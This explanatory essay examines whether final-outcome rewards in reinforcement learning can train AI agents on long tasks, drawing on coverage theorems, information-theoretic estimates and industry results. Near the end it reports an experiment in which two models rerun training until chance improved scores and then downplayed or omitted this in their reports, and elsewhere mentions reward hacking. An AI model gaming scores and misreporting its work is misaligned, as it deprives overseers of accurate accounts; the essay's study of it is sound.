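If every problem had the same 5.6% success rate, about 60% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, compared with 90% at a rate of 13.4%. That difference seems too small to explain why the model gained 55 percentage points on the short problems and only about 3 on the longer ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the averages may include problems the model never solved and others it solved by lucky guesses. But the model was capable of more, since it did much better on the 16-step problems when it was rewarded for partial progress.

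### What each attempt costs

Zhang gives typical lengths for language models' training attempts. A turn is one response from the model, followed in most agent tasks by a reaction from its environment.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Using websites | 5–30 | 5,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
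| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

As tasks get longer, successes become rarer and each attempt uses more tokens, and these two effects multiply. Suppose each step takes 1,000 tokens and the agent always continues to the end. At 90% reliability per step, the agent uses an average of about 29,000 tokens per success on a 10-step task, 9.7 million on a 50-step task and 3.8 billion on a 100-step task. A 100-step attempt uses only ten times as many tokens as a 10-step attempt, so most of the increase comes from failed attempts.

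An attempt can take time and computing resources that don't depend on how much text the model writes. An agent that repairs software needs a fresh copy of the program and its tools for each attempt, and one that uses outside services has to wait for them. A project whose outcome takes a month to appear yields one result per month per copy of the agent, however fast the model runs. More copies can run at once, but each has to finish before anyone can score its work.

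### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory offers another way to measure how little a final reward tells the learner. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For an attempt that succeeds with probability $s$, the result carries on average

$$H(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of all attempts succeed. At a success rate of 0.001, it is about 0.011 bits. A success would then be very informative, at nearly 10 bits, but it happens once in 1,000 attempts. Each failure carries only 0.0014 bits, because the learner could have predicted it. For the 100-step chain, the average is about 0.0004 bits per attempt.

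In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares how much information per token a model can gain from reinforcement learning and from pre-training, in which it learns to predict existing text. Pre-training provides up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits for most of the process. A reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a 2025 model's attempts ran to a million tokens, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the switch to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

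These figures assume the best case, in which half of all attempts succeed. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, each attempt provides nearly 90 times less information. However, Ord points out that the figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. The bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment rarely matters.

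The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops that last point into a reply. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which would be surprising if the number of bits alone determined how fast a model learns. Training the model to copy its own successful attempts provides far more bits, one set for each token, yet tends to work less well. The post's explanation is that most of those bits concern incidental wording, while the outcome reward contains only information about success. The post is presented as speculative and has no new measurements, but the contrast with copying is a good reason not to treat bits as a measure of learning speed.

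The reply doesn't help much when successes are rare. Suppose ten bits of information would be enough for a model to switch to a better approach. If half of its attempts succeed, ten attempts could provide those bits. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, the model needs about 880 attempts, even if it learns all it can from each result. The post accepts that a model must already succeed at a reasonable rate before this kind of training can work, so its disagreement with Ord is mainly about tasks the model can sometimes do.

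The evidence is weaker on whether the scarcity of information slows progress at the largest scale. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives the same gain as 100 times more computation when answering. Epoch AI's response, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), calls the data behind such estimates thin. Even a firm estimate would not show that scarce information is the cause, since a shortage of good training problems could also lead to poor returns.

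### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula $p^n$ assumes that the agent is equally reliable at every step. It was too optimistic for the model that Motwani and colleagues tested on their arithmetic chains. The model solved 82.79% of single problems, which predicts 68.54% for chains of two and 56.75% for chains of three, but it solved only 35.06% and 20.07%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to extra skills that long chains demand, such as keeping track of earlier answers.

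Estimating success from average reliability per step can also be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 81% on the other half. Its average reliability is 90%, which predicts a success rate of 0.5% over 50 steps. But it succeeds on about 60% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, so its overall rate is 30%. Mistakes lower the success rate less when they cluster in a few attempts than when they are spread evenly over all of them. However, almost all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the harder tasks still produce almost no updates.

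Recovery from errors makes a larger difference. An agent that is 90% reliable per step and repairs nine out of ten mistakes is effectively 99% reliable, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 1 in 37,600 to 37%. If it notices every mistake immediately and can always try again, it will succeed given enough time, and needs about 111 tries on average. Fu and colleagues describe mathematical reasoning similarly, as a growing collection of results that survive later errors because the model can return to them. Recovery works less well when the agent can't tell that it has made a mistake, or can't undo it, such as after sending an email or deleting a file.

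The noise calculations depend on similar assumptions. Zhang estimates that 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio for each action roughly 100 times worse than one turn, which is close to the squared ratio in the example of 100 decisions. But later in the same survey, Zhang denies that variance follows any "universal horizon-only multiplier". Variance depends on how the effects of different actions vary together, what the algorithm subtracts from the reward, and which attempts the agent tends to make. Two tasks of 100 turns can therefore need very different numbers of attempts.

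## When a final reward is enough

Most of the evidence that long tasks weaken outcome rewards comes from chains of steps in which one mistake ruins the result, and from algorithms that credit every step with the final reward. A better algorithm might learn more from the same attempts, and many tasks can still succeed after a mistake. Three theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 address these objections and attribute most of the difficulty to something other than length, so the second premise needs amending.

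### Working out step rewards from totals

A delivery company that records only the total time of each journey can still estimate how long each road takes, by comparing journeys that share some roads. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a learner can do something similar with rewards. Their learner has a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$ of past attempts. Each record $\tau$ lists the state $s_h$ and action $a_h$ at every step $h$, but only the total reward $R$. The learner looks for the step-by-step reward function whose sums best match the totals:

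$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( \sum_{h} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards on a second batch of attempts, and passes that batch to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

The method depends on coverage, which is how much probability the collected data gives to the behaviour the agent must learn. Let $d^{\pi}$ be the probability of an event under the policy $\pi$ that the designer wants to evaluate, and $d^{\text{off}}$ its probability under the policy that collected the data. Coverage can compare whole attempts or single steps:

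$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{off}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h = s,\, a_h = a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s_h = s,\, a_h = a)}$$

Larger values mean worse coverage, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ and $C_{\text{traj}}$ can differ enormously. Suppose a task has 100 steps with two actions each, the state is only the step number, and the data come from an agent that chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. The target policy always takes the first action. On average, that action appears at any given step in half of the recorded attempts, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The complete target sequence appears on average once in $2^{100}$ attempts, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about $10^{30}$.

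Jia and colleagues prove that single-step coverage is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated and true returns of a policy differ by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of attempts. For a fixed accuracy, the number of attempts in this bound grows with $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$. If coverage stays the same, going from 100 to 1,000 steps raises it 1,000-fold. That is expensive, but in a chain with 90% reliability per step, the same change makes success about $10^{41}$ times rarer.

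When the estimated rewards match every total, an overestimate early in an attempt can cancel an underestimate later, but only in ways that do no harm. The proof relies on states that many attempts pass through. Suppose a crossroads has two roads in and two roads out, and the data include all four combinations. If the estimate for one road in were too high relative to the other, no adjustment to the roads out could correct all four totals. The only possible error is a constant one, such as an extra minute on both roads in and a minute less on both roads out. This is harmless because every journey through the crossroads uses one road in and one road out.

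An agent that can restart from the middle of a task can also get step rewards from outcomes by estimating each action's advantage. The advantage is the average final reward after the action minus the average from the state where it was taken, with the same fixed policy completing the task in both cases. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding actions by their advantage preserves the best policy, whichever fixed policy is used. Without the subtraction, the method can fail. In one small example where returns range from 0 to 1, it produces a policy whose return is at least 1/3 below the best possible. They conclude that if step-by-step feedback works better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in current algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

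### Why text is a hard case

The theorem applies to chains too, but there the exponential growth reappears in the coverage coefficient. Take two tasks of 100 steps, each with a single reward at the end, and an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time. In the first task, every correct step adds a hundredth to the final score, so the state only has to record the step number. A perfect policy takes each correct action with probability 1 and the agent takes it with probability 0.9, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is about 1.1. In the second task, any mistake reduces the score to zero, so the state also has to record whether the agent has made one. A perfect policy always completes the last step without a mistake on record, while the agent does so about once in 37,600 attempts, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is about 37,600.

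A further problem arises when a language model writes one token at a time. Its state is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that single-step coverage is then essentially the same as whole-attempt coverage. Even the coin-tossing example would have a coefficient of $2^{100}$ if the state included every earlier toss. A trained model treats similar texts alike, so it probably does better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much better.

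### Exploring with only a final score

The guarantee of Jia and colleagues also requires someone to have collected the data already. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has to explore and collect its own. Since there is no fixed dataset to measure, they use a property of the environment called coverability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H} \; \max_{h,\,\pi,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h = s,\, a_h = a)}{\mu_h(s, a)}$$

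Each $\mu_h$ is a distribution of data over the states and actions at step $h$. Coverability is therefore the coverage that the best possible dataset would give the policy it covers worst. In an environment with 10 states and two actions, spreading the data evenly gives every state-action pair a probability of 1/20, so coverability is at most 20 however long the task lasts. If every possible text of $N$ tokens counts separately, with $k$ options per token and no restriction on policies, coverability is $k^N$.

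Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after a number of attempts on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. This is about $H$ times the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees every step's reward. Over 100 steps, the lack of step rewards could thus cost a factor of 100, much like the earlier example in which one decision out of 100 determined the result.

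The agent has to explore with some care to get this guarantee. Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent's only real choice is between actions A and B at the second. The true rewards are 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for A or 0.19 for B. A mistaken reward model gives 0 for the first step, then 0.38 for A or 0.39 for B. Both models predict a total of 0.39 for B. An agent that adopts the mistaken model chooses B, gets the total it predicted and never tries A, which would have earned 0.40. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids this because it evaluates reward models and future values together and favours the most optimistic combination that fits the data. The true model predicts 0.40 for A, so the agent tries A.

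This kind of optimism is hard to compute for large models. In general, the algorithm must solve a nested optimization problem that Chen and colleagues describe as computationally inefficient, although a simpler version works when actions have predictable effects. The bound is therefore on the number of attempts an ideal learner would need, and GRPO may need far more.

### An exponential gap in two steps

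Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse than step rewards. The agent has to find a hidden direction $v$ in a space with $d$ dimensions, and its first action is a guess $a$ from a long list of candidates. The product $a \cdot v$ measures how close the guess is, and equals 1 when it is exactly right. The average rewards for the two steps are

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\max(0,\, a \cdot v - b) + a \cdot v + 1\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - a \cdot v\right]$$

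and their sum is

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\, a \cdot v - b)$$

The first reward gives the agent credit for being close, and the second subtracts the same amount. With $b = 2/3$ and the candidates spaced far enough apart, every wrong guess has an average total of 2/3 and the right one has 7/9. An agent that sees only totals has to try the candidates one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with $d$. For $d = 100$, the construction allows about 640 million candidates. If the agent sees the second reward separately, it can tell whether it is getting closer or farther away, and the number of attempts it needs grows only with $d^2$.

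The difficulty comes from how the two rewards add up. The task's length cannot explain the gap, since the horizon is 2. The gap is consistent with the general bound because coverability here is at least as large as the number of candidates. Step rewards remove the need for good coverage by pointing the agent towards candidates it has never tried.

### What the starting model must already do

A language model starts reinforcement learning with whatever it learned in pre-training. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how far outcome rewards can improve such a model. In their setting, each prompt has one correct answer of $N$ tokens, each token has $k$ options, and training adjusts only a final linear layer. They measure the training required in reward queries, each of which checks whether one attempt is correct.

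If the base model, the one that training starts from, gives the correct answer a likelihood of at least $\alpha$, a version of policy gradient can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

queries, ignoring logarithms. Here $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. No algorithm that sees only outcomes can do much better in the worst case. So for prompts the base model sometimes answers correctly, plain policy gradient with a final reward is already close to optimal.

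To get the average error over all prompts below some level $\varepsilon$, the learner has to deal with harder prompts as well. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile of a base model $q$ as

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\left\{\alpha \in [0,1] : \Pr_x\big(q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\big) \le \varepsilon\right\}$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the correct answer to prompt $x$. If someone ranks the prompts from hardest to easiest for the base model, this is the likelihood of the correct answer for the prompt a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way up. The main term in the number of queries is its reciprocal.

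Suppose every answer is a string of 20 digits. The base model gives the correct answer a likelihood of 0.5 on 70% of prompts and 0.01 on another 20%. On the last 10% it guesses blindly, so the likelihood is $10^{-20}$.

| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Main term in the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 5% | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{20}$ |

The base model's error is about 65%, so outcome rewards can help a great deal before they stall on the last tenth of the prompts. Process rewards, which score intermediate steps, avoid that stall in this setting. If the learner can check after each digit whether the answer is right so far, it needs at most about 10 tries for each of 20 digits, or 200 in total. In general, the worst case falls from $k^N$ to $Nk$, leaving out a factor of $1/\gamma^2$ that applies to both. The base model then only has to find the next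 correct token after a correct beginning, which is a much weaker requirement than getting the whole answer right. An agent that is 90% reliable per step easily meets it on a 100-step chain, even though it almost never completes the chain.

This seems to conflict with the finding that learners can recover step rewards from totals. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reconcile the two by distinguishing between judging attempts and finding good ones. A learner may be able to train an accurate judge from a reasonable number of scored attempts, but even with a perfect judge, a learner searching for a 20-digit answer still has $10^{20}$ candidates to try.

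They illustrate the barrier with a small artificial task in which each answer has 128 tokens, with 32 options per token. For four of the 32 groups of prompts, the base model gave the correct answer a likelihood below $10^{-12}$. Training with outcome rewards used about 4 million attempts and improved none of the four groups, while training with process rewards raised the average likelihood of correct answers in those groups. Outcome training was very unlikely to improve them, because the model would have needed about a trillion attempts at those prompts to expect one success.

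The theory leaves out several things that help real models. Most tasks have many acceptable answers, and practice on easy problems can improve a large network on hard ones in ways that a worst-case bound does not reflect. These results also assume perfectly accurate process rewards, but trained scorers make mistakes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 500 mathematics problems. Both the base version and the version with further training scored zero on the hardest problems. But the test used only 64 answers per problem, and a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would usually score zero with that many samples.

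Results on agent tasks are more encouraging for outcome rewards. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares trained models with their base models by the share of tasks they solve at least once in $K$ attempts. The trained models stayed ahead as $K$ grew, including those trained by GRPO with only an outcome reward, and this held across several model families. If training only made existing successes more frequent, the base models should have caught up. This counts against the strong claim that outcome rewards can never take a model beyond what its base model could do. The results are still consistent with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's narrower claim, because a limited number of attempts can't distinguish a very rare success from an impossible one, and training with an outcome reward can make use of a rare success once it occurs.

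Coverage therefore limits learning from a final reward more than task length does. Length matters most when it reduces coverage, as it does in any task where many steps must all go right. If coverage doesn't fall, a longer task still takes more training, but the amount grows polynomially with length rather than exponentially.

### Go, mathematics and current practice

A final reward can be enough even when a task takes many steps. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero, one of the best-known successes of outcome-only training, reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, with a reward only for winning or losing. A game of Go can last more than 200 moves.

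Self-play gives the learner a steady supply of both successes and failures, which most long tasks don't. Every game of Go under AlphaGo Zero's rules has a winner, so even two beginners moving at random produce one win and one loss. As the program improves, its opponent improves equally, so it keeps winning about half its games, the rate at which a win-or-loss result carries the most information. The steadily stronger opponent acts as a curriculum, although nobody has to write the schedule and the games don't start out short. A beginner at software engineering has no equally weak opponent to beat and may never produce a working program. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead at every move and trained its policy to match the search results, which turned the final reward into detailed guidance for each move.

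DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, drew wide attention to outcome rewards for language models. Its developers relied mainly on automatic checks of final answers. They reported trying process reward models but dropping them, partly because of reward hacking. The base model had learned from large amounts of mathematics and code and could already solve some of the problems. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's results support using a final reward in this situation, so R1's success is little evidence about tasks on which the starting model always fails.

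DeepSeek has since taken a more mixed approach. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company added records of agents at work to the model's earlier training data. It then fine-tuned separate specialist models and trained each with GRPO. Rule-based checks or test cases score tasks that a program can verify, and a language model judges the others against a written rubric. To combine the specialists, DeepSeek replaced a final stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. This gives the student feedback at every step, but only on what a teacher can already do.

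Another Chinese company, Moonshot, added explicit auxiliary rewards for Kimi K2.5, a system in which one model divides work among several others. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the model dividing the work earned a reward for the final result, plus smaller ones for real gains in speed and for getting every helper to finish. Moonshot reduced the weights of the two smaller rewards to zero during training. It hasn't published enough detail to show how much they contributed.

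DeepSeek's methods raise a problem for the fourth premise. Training on records of agents at work and fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can both make successful attempts more common without changing the reward. Developers can sometimes fix poor coverage by improving the starting model, and a final reward may then be enough for the remaining training.

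## Whether greater capability removes the limit or moves it

A stronger starting model can learn more tasks from a final reward alone, but it also encourages people to set harder ones. According to premise 3, there will always be tasks that agents fail at, and these tasks will get longer as agents improve.

### Better agents and longer tasks

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never completes a 100-step task in which any mistake ruins the result. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it completes about 37% of such tasks, so it can learn plenty from a reward given only at the end. If its developer then moves it to 1,000-step tasks of the same kind, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and again learns very little from a final reward.

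| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 37,600 | never in practice | never in practice |
| 99% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | never in practice |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |

An agent that completes half of its attempts at tasks of some length completes about one in 1,000 at ten times that length, since $0.5^{10}$ is 1/1,024. This holds at every level of ability, whether the original length is 7 steps or 7,000. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, but the lengths at which it almost always fails also increase about tenfold.

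On a fixed task, though, the limit goes away as reliability improves. If an insurer's claims each need 100 steps, an agent that is 99.9% reliable per step handles about 90% of them and has little use for an auxiliary reward. The convergence claim is right in that case. Premise 3 therefore holds only if designers keep assigning tasks longer than their agents can reliably complete. To keep an agent as limited as before, they have to lengthen the tasks about as fast as the error rate falls. The arithmetic doesn't imply that they will, and people may have few uses for tasks beyond a certain length.

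At least one leading developer currently meets the condition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were giving their coding agents more complex and longer-running tasks, although they rarely handed over high-level planning. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* (2026) describes the same effect among customers, who can now fix processes that used to take too much specialist time. The customer account is weaker evidence than the researchers' own habits, because OpenAI profits from customer demand and so has a reason to describe it as growing.

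### The big world hypothesis

The condition would be unnecessary if the world were always too big for the agent. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, the textbook's co-author, call this idea the big world hypothesis. As Javed presented it in 2023 at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Such an agent does better if it keeps adjusting an approximate policy than if it settles on a fixed one. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say that simulators, too, are far simpler than the world.

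Larger computers would not obviously close the gap, because an agent is part of the world it has to understand. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains that an agent modelling its environment in every detail would also have to model itself completely, and that self-model would be as big as the whole agent.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment can carry out any computation, and every part of it follows the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a machine that occupies a finite patch of this environment. However large the patch, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that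 the agent cannot produce.

Their main results concern agents that pursue a quantity called interactivity:

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

Here $b$ records the agent's observations and actions, $T$ is the number of future steps considered, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the same sequence when it can also consult the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores about zero, because its future is simple with or without the past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

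Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can reach. They also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, when interactivity is measured with the agent's own prediction errors instead of program length. Added capacity therefore raises the limit without removing it, since the agent can always use that capacity for more complex behaviour.

This doesn't apply to most tasks a designer might choose. If the designer rewards an agent in the infinite grid for repeating each symbol it receives, a very small machine can do this perfectly forever without learning anything, regardless of the grid's size. Every agent has some behaviour it cannot produce, but the designer's task may not require that behaviour. Interactivity, by contrast, becomes more demanding as the agent grows. In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so it had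 no outside task.

The original hypothesis is about "many problems", and it seems to fit some that people care about. An investment fund competes with other funds that can buy the same AI models, so the same task gets harder as its agents get better. In competitive work like this, the condition for premise 3 can be met without any decision by the designer.

Even then, the big world hypothesis is mainly about what an agent can represent, while premise 3 is about what it can learn from a final reward. The fund's agent may see a profit or loss every day even if it is far too small to represent the best trading policy. A different reward might help it because it is limited, but its rewards are not rare. The hypothesis supports the idea that agents will stay bounded in some respects, but it doesn't establish that they will keep getting too little feedback on long tasks.

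### Learning long tasks from short ones

Agents need a reward only during training, and a company can give them longer tasks than the ones they were trained on. If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, a developer could train on short tasks with only a final reward and avoid the problem in premise 2.

The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay from about mid-2025, that something like this was already happening. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web, writes reports and can generate millions of tokens for one request. OpenAI had said it trained the product on browsing and programming tasks with the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model. Lambert inferred that training had made the model more reliable at the separate parts of a long job, and that its long-running behaviour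 came from prompting and from letting it run for longer. He thought the same was probably true of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. His inference rests on a short public description, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that trained on short tasks and tested on long ones.

The software around a model, often called a harness, can also help it complete longer tasks. The harness runs the model in a loop, stores notes, operates tools and retries failed steps. In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and they treat how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness as an open problem. A harness that splits a month's work into hundreds of short assignments gives the model a shorter horizon on each one without changing the reward.

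When a task requires every step to succeed, practice on short tasks can at first prepare an agent for much longer ones. An agent that is 90% reliable on each step completes 35% of ten-step tasks, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on those tasks raises its per-step reliability to 99%, it can complete more than a third of 100-step tasks without having trained on any.

An agent learns less from short tasks as it masters them. At 99.9% reliability per step, it succeeds on 99% of ten-step tasks, and about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the agent learns nothing from those groups. Yet it fails most 1,000-step tasks. To keep improving, it needs tasks that it sometimes fails. One way to supply them is to lengthen the tasks as it improves, which is a curriculum even if the only reward at each length is the final one. Transfer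 from short tasks therefore weakens the case for auxiliary rewards more than the case for curricula.

Transfer also depends on whether long tasks consist of the same steps as short ones. The model that Motwani and colleagues tested did far worse on chains of arithmetic problems than expected from its success on single problems. Longer projects also need abilities that short tasks never use, such as realising on the third day that the first day's plan was wrong.

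Lambert also considers training directly on the long tasks with sparse final rewards. At the time, attempts at mathematics and coding problems took between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the next tasks under discussion would take between 1 million and 100 million. He thinks the approach is worth trying mostly because simple methods have worked before. Final rewards at a larger scale did better on mathematics and code than process reward models, which many researchers had expected to be necessary. The same could happen on longer tasks if developers overcame two obstacles. Their algorithms would have to learn from a single reward given after millions of tokens. They would also have to learn from outdated attempts, because the model may change before a long attempt finishes.

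Lambert was slightly pessimistic about training on long tasks from a final reward alone, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Language models practise many similar problems several times each, and conventional reinforcement learning relies on simulators that run huge numbers of attempts in parallel. A scientific experiment that takes days allows neither. He compared this with complex robotics, where training a whole system from a final reward is not the leading method. He also expected sparser rewards to make over-optimisation worse, because training could alter many intermediate steps in ways that are hard to detect. If he is right, leaving out auxiliary rewards will not prevent exploitation.

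Developers now train on longer attempts than they did in 2025. Zhang's 2026 survey gives a length of up to a million tokens for operating a desktop computer, which is the bottom of the range that Lambert described. Attempts of 100 million tokens would still be a hundred times longer.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that greater capability can overcome the limit. A proof is a long chain of steps, and one false step can make the whole proof worthless. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, or very roughly 1 million to 20 million tokens.

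A month earlier, the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Then on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. By early December, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

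Suppose a proof takes 1,000 dependent steps and an agent finds it in one attempt out of ten. The agent's effective reliability, after it corrects its own mistakes, is then about 99.8% per step. Whatever the true numbers are, these results refute any version of premise 3 that implies agents will remain unable to complete long chains of reasoning.

These results are less informative about rewards. A completed proof doesn't show how its author was trained, because a model rewarded only for correct final answers could write the same proof as one rewarded for every sound intermediate result. The Riemann proof was also a joint effort rather than a single long attempt by an agent working alone. Alpöge chose the setting in which to look for an argument, and Claude went well beyond him towards the end.

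Mathematics also makes checking unusually easy. Lean, a computer language for formal proofs, can verify an argument line by line, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean experts have confirmed the proof. An agent that can detect a bad step and try again doesn't need to be very reliable at each step, and a failed attempt wastes only computation. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. If he is right, many tasks that now count as long and difficult could soon be routine.

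Even in mathematics, the model produced no announced result on about nine in ten of the problems. OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems these were, so outsiders cannot tell whether they needed longer proofs or needed ideas that the model was unlikely to produce at any length.

### Work that is expensive to check

Progress on ordinary research tasks is also fast, but less complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help.

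| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success also falls more slowly as tasks get longer than the chain model predicts. If doubling a task's length meant that agents had to succeed twice in a row, the success rate would drop from 46% to 21%, but the actual rate is 35%. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain this, as could agents recovering from their errors.

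Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same results, gives 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. That figure bears on whether agents could solve the reward problem by designing their own training tasks. The account also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone.

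A longer research project produced much weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and they played this down in their reports or left it out.

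Newer models' training data probably included SDPO, but the models still fell short of the original result, so finding the idea was only part of the difficulty. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better on this task than models from a year earlier would have.

These agents had a numerical score to aim for, so the lack of a test cannot explain their failure. But testing a training method takes hours of computing and the result varies by chance, while a proof checker gives a definite answer with little computing. The amount of computing needed to get feedback may therefore matter as much as whether a task has a correct answer.

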